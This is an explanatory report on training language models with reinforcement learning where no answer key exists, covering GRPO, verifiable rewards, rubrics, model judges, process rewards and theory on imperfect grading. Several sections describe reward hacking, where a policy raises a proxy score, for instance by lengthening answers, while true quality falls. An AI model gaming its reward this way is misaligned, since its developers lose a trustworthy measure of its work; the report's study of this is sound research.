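# Training AI on tasks without an answer key: rubrics, model judges and supervision of reasoning steps

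## What an answer key does in training, and which tasks lack one

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve a language model after it has learned to write from large amounts of text. The model writes several answers to a question, and some procedure scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers like the higher-scoring ones become more likely. Whether the model's answers are better after many thousands of rounds depends on what the scores measured.

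In mathematics and programming, a program can score a model's work by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running the code against tests. Reinforcement learning on such tasks has produced very large gains. But much of what people ask of language models, such as medical advice, legal analysis, research plans and essays, can't be checked this way. For these tasks researchers build substitutes, including written marking schemes, language models that grade other language models, and scores for single steps of reasoning. It is an open question whether training on these substitutes can produce gains like those in mathematics.

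### How a score changes the model

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. An *answer key* here means whatever is used to score the policy's answers during training: a known solution, a set of tests, or a manufactured substitute for either.

One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, which receive scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO converts each score into an *advantage*:

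$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers a question four times and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update then makes the first and fourth answers more likely and the other two less likely.

The quantity that GRPO maximizes, in the form that DeepSeek later used, is an average over questions of

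$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\Big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clip limits how far one round can push. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for instance, a good answer earns nothing further once it has become 20% more probable. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

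Earlier methods used a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how well an answer would do, and took that prediction as the baseline. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computation. However, an answer's advantage then depends only on how it compares with the other answers to the same question. If the answers are all wrong or all right, every score equals the mean and the question provides no training signal. The policy must therefore succeed sometimes before this kind of training can help.

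Dividing by the standard deviation has odder effects, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the resulting biases among GRPO's trade-offs. If one answer in sixteen is right, its advantage is about +3.9, against +1 when half of the answers are right. The division also erases the size of the differences. If a grader gives the four answers 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62 instead of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the advantages are still +1, −1, −1 and +1. That does no harm when the scores mean "right" and "wrong", but when a grader's scores vary by 0.02 from one reading to the next, the update treats that noise as a real difference in quality.

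### The key in mathematics and in code

The scores in the formula can come from any source. In *DeepSeekMath* they came from a trained model, and the policy's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. When the score comes from an exact check, researchers call it a *verifiable reward*, and they call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the existing training objective but replaced the trained reward model with a checking function.

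*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes such a key in detail. The math training data held 26,000 questions, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its reference answer. The policy scored 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The programming data held 17,000 competition problems, and a solution had to pass hidden tests for correctness and speed. There were also 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real software projects, where the repaired code had to pass the project's tests.

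Even here someone has to make the key. Programming contests often keep their tests private, so for one collection of problems DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. The team threw out the tests that known correct solutions failed, then kept those that caught known wrong solutions. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. But a task that lacks a key can sometimes be given one. If someone writes a theorem in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, software can check a proof line by line. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 open problems stated in Lean.

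*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal logic, factual questions that can be looked up in a database, and games with a winner to the list of checkable domains. It also notes that an answer can still pass the check without being correct, for example when a program satisfies weak tests. Similarly, when only the final number is checked, a policy that reaches the right number through a faulty argument scores the same 1 as a policy that argued well. A score based only on the finished answer is called an *outcome reward*.

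### What exact checks achieved

The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025. DeepSeek started with a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and trained it using GRPO with only rule-based rewards. Half of the reward was for correctness and half for putting the reasoning and the answer in the prescribed format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7%.

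The model's answers grew longer as training went on, although nobody had shown it how to reason at greater length, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy improved most on the hardest problems in MATH, from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easy ones levelled off early.

The key mattered in large part because of the scale of the run. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million scored answers. No panel of experts could have marked that many, but a program can, and it applies the same standard to the last answer as to the first, however much the policy changes during training.

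The reward alone may not explain this result, for two reasons. First, DeepSeek had trained the base model on a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, so reinforcement learning had plausible solutions to select from. Second, the 2024 AIME took place before the base model's data cutoff in July 2024, so the data could have included its questions. DeepSeek filtered out passages that matched test questions, but concedes that such a filter misses paraphrases. However, R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff, so memory of the questions can't be the main explanation.

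AIME is no longer a useful measure of the best systems. A harder test is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research organization Epoch AI. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Later that month henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported that Astra had solved the last remaining problem. The 5% score is for the original 50 problems and the 97.6% score is for a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in June 2026, but the rise is far too large for the correction to explain.

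This later rise can't be credited to verifiable rewards, because nearly everything changed between the leading systems of July 2025 and Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. A model also doesn't necessarily lead in every domain where answers can be checked. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics, but 164 on its software engineering index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. The FrontierMath series shows how far AI has come in mathematics, but R1-Zero is better evidence of what an exact key can do, because the same model can be compared before and after a known kind of training.

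### A reply to a worried patient

Suppose a woman tells an AI medical assistant that she has had a headache for three days and has read that this can mean a brain tumour. She asks whether she should go to hospital. A good reply would ask about signs that call for urgent care, such as a sudden and very severe onset, a stiff neck with fever, or weakness on one side. It would tell her that most headaches have harmless causes without promising that hers does. It would also say when to see a doctor, in words a frightened person can take in.

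This is a *judgement task*: some answers are plainly better than others, but no program can mark them right or wrong. There is no reference text to match, because two excellent replies may share hardly a sentence. A program could check that the reply mentions a doctor or stays under 200 words, but a bad reply can do both. The patient's outcome isn't a reliable test either, since careless advice often turns out fine. Experienced doctors would probably disagree about how firmly to send her to hospital.

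Training on mathematics does not always improve a model on tasks without an answer key. DeepSeek trained its later model, DeepSeek-R1, in stages, one of which was reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. During that stage, the model's accuracy on AIME rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two benchmarks of open-ended requests, where a GPT-4 model compares answers, its score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0 but fell from 77.0 to 73.2 on ArenaHard. To improve on judgement tasks as it did on mathematics, a model seems to need a training score for those tasks.

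### The substitutes

The older substitute is a *reward model* trained on preferences. People, or another language model, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the reward model learns to give each answer a number $r$, in such a way that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two numbers are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning, and if $A$'s number is higher by 2, $A$ wins about 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the policy to raise $r$. When people make the choices, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works in any domain where someone can say which of two answers is better, so it applies to far more tasks than an exact check does.

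However, the reward model learns how a particular set of judges chose, and their reasons remain implicit in the data. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, points out that the developer loses control over the separate criteria and that the reward model can come to rely on incidental features such as length or formatting. DeepSeek took precautions against this when it labeled 66,000 pairs of answers for its helpfulness model. It had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, discarded pairs with no clear winner, and made sure that the winning answers were about as long as the losing ones.

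Even so, as training continued, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the policy's results in programming contests fell. This is *reward hacking*: the policy raises the score without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure, or while lowering it. The score used in training is a *proxy reward*, and detecting the hacking requires another measure to compare it with. DeepSeek had the programming results. More generally, a *reference score* comes from a stronger or independent grader that plays no part in training.

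Newer substitutes try to make grading more explicit. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for the answer to a given prompt. For the patient's message, it might give 5 points for asking about warning signs, 5 for saying when to seek urgent care, 3 for not promising that she is well, and 2 for calm, plain language. A reply that meets every criterion but the third earns 12 of 15 points, or 0.8. Physicians wrote rubrics of this kind for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Wolfe observes that a verifiable reward is the limiting case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a program can check. The patient rubric differs from a verifiable reward in who decides whether a criterion is met and in what the list leaves out. If the reply also recommended a dangerous dose of painkillers, it would still score 0.8, because no criterion mentions doses.

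When there are millions of answers to score, the rubric is usually applied by a *judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers. A judge can also work without a rubric, by giving a whole answer a mark or by choosing between two whole answers (*holistic judging*). According to Wolfe, judges tend to favor longer answers, answers in certain positions in the prompt, and text they wrote themselves. They also grade poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, which is a problem if the aim is to train a policy to outperform its judge.

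A *process reward* scores each intermediate step of the reasoning, and a model trained to give such scores is a *process reward model*, or PRM. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO with process rewards, the PRM scores every step of every answer in the group, and each word's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. The policy therefore learns where an argument went wrong, not just that it did. But a PRM is a trained grader, and DeepSeek used none in R1-Zero's training because it had seen policies exploit such graders in long runs.

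Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that scores from reward models and judges remain proxies for the intended objective, however widely they extend feedback. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that scaling up pure reinforcement learning is still an open challenge for tasks without a reliable reward model, such as writing.

### What would count as a gain like those in mathematics

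Almost any training raises the score it trains on, so from here on this report judges a method by whether its gain is large, keeps growing with more training, and holds on a measure that was not the reward. R1-Zero meets all three conditions. It gained 62 percentage points on AIME and was still improving thousands of steps into the run. The AIME problems came from a contest outside the training questions, and their answers leave no room for a grader to be fooled.

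In DeepSeek-R1's final stage, by contrast, the team did add preference-trained reward models. Scores rose by a large amount, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard. But DeepSeek used those reward models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, having found that more might lead to reward hacking, so the second part of the standard fails or is at least untested. The third part is doubtful too. A GPT-4 model graded both benchmarks, and DeepSeek had labelled the training pairs for its helpfulness model with ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the reward and the test had much in common. Human voters on the comparison site Chatbot Arena did place the finished model level with the best systems of January 2025, once the site had corrected for style. That is independent evidence that the model was good, but the voters never saw the version from before the final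 stage, so we can't tell from their votes how much of the 25-point rise on AlpacaEval they would have noticed.

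## What theory says about learning from imperfect grades

Every judge, rubric and reward model gives some wrong grades. Some of these errors only slow training, while others push it in the wrong direction. Fairly simple mathematics explains much of the difference.

### Verifier's law

The best-known general claim about trainable tasks is a conjecture. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), starts from the observation that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Sudoku is an example. The reverse also happens: anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it takes years to find out whether the diet works. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make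 a task trainable:

1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank many solutions to the same problem, rather than just accept or reject them.

The reply to the worried patient has some of these properties if a judge scores it against a rubric. The judge takes only seconds and can score thousands of replies in parallel, and scores out of 15 can be used to rank them. But doctors may disagree about the best reply (property 1), and nobody knows in advance how closely the judge's score matches the reply's quality (property 4). On Wei's account, the prospects of judgement tasks therefore depend mostly on these two properties.

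Wei offers no proof, and "proportional" can't be meant literally, since he gives no unit of verifiability. His main evidence is that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the easy-to-check ones. His explanation is still plausible: a fast and accurate check allows many training updates, each carrying a lot of information.

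He also points out that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing for it, such as by writing tests for a programming problem. Writing a rubric is the same kind of preparation, so the law doesn't rule out large gains on judgement tasks. The law doesn't specify how much error the grading can contain before the gains disappear.

### Random errors

Suppose that every answer to a question is either good or bad. A judge passes a good answer with probability $t$ and a bad one with probability $f$, and a pass scores 1. If the policy writes a good answer with probability $p$, its expected score is

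$$S = p\,t + (1-p)\,f = f + (t-f)\,p$$

An exact check has $t = 1$ and $f = 0$, so the expected score is $p$. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, raising the share of good answers by ten percentage points raises the expected score by 0.06 instead of 0.10. Learning is slower, but whatever raises the score still raises the share of good answers. The exceptions are $t = f$, when the policy learns nothing from the judge, and $t < f$, when it learns to write bad answers.

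GRPO, which rescales the scores within each group, shows the same effect. In a large group where half the answers are good, the exact check gives good answers an advantage of +1 and bad answers −1. The judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ gives them average advantages of +0.61 and −0.61.

Grading errors do more harm when good answers are rare. If one answer in sixteen is good, this judge passes five bad answers for every good one, and the average advantage of a good answer drops from +3.9 to +1.2. Bad answers still do slightly worse than average, so training still moves the policy in the right direction, but it needs many more graded answers to distinguish the difference from noise. This is likely to happen on hard judgement tasks, because the policy seldom writes an excellent answer.

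The gap $t - f$ can be small even when a judge's accuracy is high. If 90% of the answers in a test set are good, a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time, although its gap is zero. To avoid this problem, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the judge's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones, which gives $(1 + t - f)/2$. But no such measure is enough to choose a judge for training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) found that ranking judges by their agreement with a stronger grader does not fully match ranking them by the training results they produce.

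### Errors that the policy can bring about

The calculation assumed that the judge treats all good answers alike and all bad answers alike, but real judges don't. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic errors such as sensitivity to prompt wording and answer position, and warns that a judge's performance can vary across the answers it evaluates. The policy can learn to cause the judge's mistakes if they depend on something the policy controls.

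Length is the simplest example. Suppose a judge passes answers with these probabilities:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Suppose also that a fifth of the policy's good answers and a fifth of its bad answers are long. The averages are then $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, as before, so a researcher who measured only those two numbers would see no difference between the judges.

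However, the policy now has two ways to raise its score. Suppose a quarter of its answers are good. Increasing the share of good answers by ten percentage points raises its expected score by 0.06. Increasing the share of long answers by ten percentage points raises it by 0.059, although no answer has improved. If the grading errors were random, writing more long answers would not raise the expected score.

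Adding words is probably much easier for a language model than learning which warning signs matter in a headache, so we should expect the answers to grow longer before they grow better. Once every answer is long, $t$ is 0.98 and $f$ is 0.90. The gap has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.08, so the judge rewards right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. If long replies also make the advice to go to hospital harder to find, training will lower the quality while raising the score.

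More data does not fix this, because averaging over many answers cancels random mistakes but makes the judge's bias toward length show up more reliably. A developer who knows about the bias can correct for it, as DeepSeek did by matching the lengths of winning and losing answers in its preference data. A bias that nobody has noticed, perhaps toward a confident tone or toward listing every conceivable symptom, is harder to correct. Experiments have since shown that true quality rises and then falls as a policy exploits its grader.

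### Scores that barely differ

A policy can also learn very slowly from a grader that ranks every pair of answers correctly. For example, a grader might give four replies to the patient scores of 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504, from worst to best. Its *accuracy*, which for reward models means the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 100%. But moving from the worst reply to the best raises the policy's reward by only 0.003, so the gradient it learns from is almost zero.

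Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made this precise. Their *reward variance* measures how widely a grader spreads its scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is therefore ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the score used in training.

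They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one good answer a high score and every other answer a much lower one, so the policy quickly learns to give the good answer. The proof assumes the policy has a separate adjustable number for each possible answer, so nothing it learns about one answer carries over to another. Real language models do generalize, so the theorem shows only that this result is possible, not that it is typical. The analysis also assumes exact gradients and very small updates, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers.

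Experiments in the same paper support this. Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They made a perfectly accurate grader by compressing those scores without changing any ranking. Training with this grader raised true quality significantly more slowly than training with graders that spread their scores more widely, even though those graders ranked at most 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. In the first couple of passes through the training questions, a less accurate grader even worked better than the true-quality score. With longer training, though, its gains levelled off sooner, and true quality could fall.

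GRPO's division by the standard deviation may not solve this problem. It enlarges small differences between scores to the usual size, but it also enlarges the noise in a judge's scores, which can easily hide differences of 0.001. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, multiplying all the scores by a constant did not change the trends.

The result predicts that lenient judges will cause problems on judgement tasks. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a judge graded learning activities designed by several AI systems. It gave all of them nearly full marks on several criteria, and the largest difference between systems was under 7% of the scale. Expert teachers were more discerning. A model trained with that judge's scores as its reward would have little to learn from.

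The spread also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that one policy can learn quickly from a reward model while another learns arbitrarily slowly from the same one. A good rubric may therefore become less useful during training, because a criterion that half the answers meet at the start adds nothing to the spread once all of them meet it. These theorems cover the speed of learning but not how good the policy is at the end of a long run.

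### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, studied that endpoint, the policy that best balances a high score against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier for an answer that scores 1.0 is about 150 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.5. The highest-scoring answers soon dominate, so it matters a great deal whether their scores are accurate.

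The theorem needs two assumptions. True quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the starting policy's answers, as it is if we measure quality by an answer's rank among them. The grader's scores are spread evenly too, and depend only on true quality, so a faulty grader is one that shuffles the ranks. Write $q(u)$ for the true quality of the answers that the grader scores $u$. The average true quality after training is then

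$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The table gives the values of this formula for a grader that ranks all answers correctly, one that reverses the order of the worst half, and one that reverses the order of the best half. The untrained policy averages 0.5. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| $\beta$ | All correct | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
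| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Reversing the order of the worst half of answers barely lowers quality. Reversing the best half does serious damage, but only later in training. The three graders give similar results under light training, but with more training, quality under this grader peaks and then falls back nearly to where it began. The comparison is fair because all three policies in a row have drifted equally far from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues also found that a grader that correctly orders just the top 10% of answers gives close to the best possible result at moderate drift, even if it misgrades the rest.

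This is a problem for judgement tasks, where distinguishing excellent answers from good ones is presumably the hard part. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone, then compared the resulting scores with GPT-4.1's direct choices between whole answers. The scores matched the choices on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% is not worse than guessing, but the policy can't learn from a tie which answer is better. When GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics by comparing four pairs of very good answers, agreement on the stronger model's answers rose to 49.2%.

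The theorem leaves out the length problem because it assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers get the same score whatever their length. A real grader may reward length in addition to having the fault that the theorem covers, and a rubric that separates the best answers perfectly today could still reward a trick that the policy hasn't yet discovered. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the best policy for the given score, which Razin and colleagues showed can take arbitrarily long.

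### Scores for steps and scores for results

All of these results concern a score for the whole answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that this score can contain almost enough information to replace scores for each step, even though a single score for a 30-step argument doesn't show where it went wrong.

They considered a fixed collection of $n$ recorded attempts, each with $H$ steps. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total for each attempt. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, and then trains as if these were real step scores. When it uses them to estimate how well a new policy would do, the error is at most of the order of

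$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The important quantity is the *coverage* $C$, the largest factor by which the new policy takes some step in some situation more often than the policy that produced the records.

The records don't need to cover whole attempts, which would be far more demanding. Suppose the old policy makes the right move half the time at each of 30 steps, and the new policy always makes it. The new policy's path is then $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as common as it was in the records. But if the moves don't affect which situation comes next, $C$ is only 2. Because different attempts pass through the same situations, it is possible to work out what each step contributed.

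Learning from step scores also needs this kind of coverage, so outcome scores are statistically no harder to learn from, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", meaning powers of $H$. For a given error, the bound on $n$ grows with $H^3$, which is 27,000 for 30 steps. Whether this factor can be removed is an open question.

For judgement tasks the theorem suggests that developers need not pay experts to mark every step if they can get trustworthy marks for finished answers. Jia and colleagues think that any advantage of step scores in practice probably comes from the training algorithms. But there are three obstacles to applying this to a language model's reasoning:

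- If each word counts as a step, the situation includes all the text so far. Two different answers then never meet again after they diverge, and, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, step coverage essentially becomes whole-attempt coverage.
- The guarantee covers records collected in advance, whereas GRPO keeps generating new answers as the policy changes.
- The totals must reflect true quality. If a judge overlooks a faulty inference in an otherwise persuasive legal argument, the fitted step rewards will inherit the mistake.

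A second theorem in the paper concerns step scores derived from outcomes, which developers commonly estimate by continuing the reasoning many times from a given step and counting how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues proved that the change in expected success from before a step to after it is a sound reward, because the policy that maximizes it also maximizes the final result. The expected success after the step is not a sound reward on its own, because it credits the same promising position again at every later step. In one constructed case, the resulting policy scores at least a third of a point below the best policy on a scale from 0 to 1. On a judgement task, either calculation would need a judge to decide what counts as success.

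The theory of step supervision is still developing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims to give the first complete account of when it helps a learner recognize correct chains of reasoning. Experiments with step labels provide more direct evidence on whether the labels help in practice.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

A developer who suspects that a judge's grades are misleading in training the policy needs a reference score, which for judgement tasks usually comes from experts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how far a judge can reduce the number of expert grades needed to estimate a model's average score.

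High agreement with experts is not enough reason to rely on a judge alone. If a judge agrees with experts on a share $r$ of answers, its estimate of a model's score can be wrong by as much as $1 - r$ in either direction. At 85% agreement, only a difference of more than 30 points between two models guarantees the right order. The errors can also systematically favor worse models. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing the answers with its own, and the models it marks are right wherever it is right and also on some questions where it is wrong. The judge then marks those additional correct answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score.

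The remedy is to combine many judge marks with a few expert marks. The developer averages the judge's marks, and then corrects the average by the judge's mean error on the answers that experts have also marked. With unlimited judge marks and the best weighting, $n$ expert marks are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. For the judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, and a model whose answers are good half the time, $\rho$ is 0.61, so 500 expert marks do the work of 800.

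The main theorem limits this saving to a factor of two when the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, however many marks the judge provides. In experiments on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on open-ended questions, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings above a factor of two, and only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. For judgement tasks, the theorem predicts that expert marking will remain a large expense for the models where progress matters most, those that may be better than any available judge.

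The limit applies to measuring a model, not to training it. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so if a judge scores all of them too high by the same amount, the error cancels. A judge could therefore give inaccurate scores and still help improve the model. The limit also applies only where the judge is no better at the task than the model. A judge that can recognize good medical advice that neither it nor the model could have written might reduce the number of labels needed by far more than half, if such judges exist.

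## How well model judges agree with human experts

Researchers test a judge by having it grade answers that experts have also graded, then counting how often the grades match. The count means little on its own, because experts also disagree with each other. Careful researchers therefore have at least two experts grade each answer, and compare the judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement among themselves.

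### Measuring agreement

Suppose a doctor checks 100 criteria from rubrics like the one for the headache patient, and a judge checks the same 100:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor: met | 70 | 10 |
| Doctor: not met | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 82 of the 100 decisions, but a judge that passed everything would agree with the doctor on 80.

*Macro-F1* separates these two judges. The F1 for a label is twice the number of times both graders chose it, divided by the sum of the doctor's and the judge's totals for that label. For "met" this is 140/158, or 0.89, and for "not met" it is 24/42, or 0.57. Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, 0.73. The other judge, which passes everything, gets 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses macro-F1 for this reason, and also computes it between two physicians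 to find out how hard the grading is.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance instead:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement the two graders would reach if each kept the same share of "met" marks but assigned them at random. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.668, so kappa is 0.46. Kappa is 0 for the judge that passes everything. Studies also report other statistics, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists more than a dozen, so readers often can't compare two studies' figures directly.

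*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) illustrates the problem with raw agreement. It tested five candidate judges for evaluating an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The candidates graded 6,853 decisions that physicians had already made for the medical benchmark HealthBench. The table covers the decisions on which the physicians agreed with each other. The gap is $t - f$, the share of met criteria that the judge passes minus the share of unmet criteria that it passes. The last two columns follow from Ren's percentages.

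| Judge | Raw agreement | Agreement on met | Agreement on not met | Gap | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes everything | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.52 | 0.64 |

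A judge that passed every criterion would have higher raw agreement with physicians than three of the five model judges, and GPT-5 has the lowest. But GPT-5 ties for the largest gap between the pass rate on criteria that physicians marked as met and the pass rate on those they marked as not met. When errors are random, this gap determines how much of a real improvement shows up in the score. Llama-4 Maverick has the highest raw agreement and the smallest gap, because it passes 55% of the criteria that physicians marked as not met.

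A judge that passes every criterion gets a low macro-F1, but the lenient judges still score higher than GPT-5 because 85% of the criteria in this set are met. A developer choosing a judge for training should therefore check separately how often it passes unmet criteria and how often it fails met ones. Agreement scores combine these two errors, which may be one reason Plesner and colleagues found that agreement with a stronger grader didn't fully predict training results.

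### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish the use of language models as judges. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and the humanities. Six models answered the questions, then GPT-4 and 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of choices, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it tends to side with the majority and individuals sometimes don't.

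These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the answers were swapped. On the first part of the questions, these exclusions removed about a third of the votes. With those votes included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random choices would give 33% agreement.

When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of the original disagreement was probably due to human carelessness, but GPT-4 may also have been persuasive when it was wrong.

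Agreement rose from about 70% when the compared models were similar in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart, which is the most important result for training. GRPO compares several answers from a single policy, and these will usually be closer in quality than answers from GPT-4 and a small 2023 model, so agreement during training is probably closer to 70%.

MT-Bench also measures only which answers people prefer. According to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), later benchmarks moved to harder pairs of answers whose correctness can be verified. Answers to judgement tasks can't be verified this way, so researchers turned to experts and rubrics.

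### Rubrics written by doctors, lawyers and financial experts

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies, about ten per conversation. Some criteria take points away, for example for dangerous advice. A model judge decides separately whether a reply meets each criterion.

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's judging on HealthBench against a separate set of 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who used 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes these physician judgements. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. It agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% in both cases.

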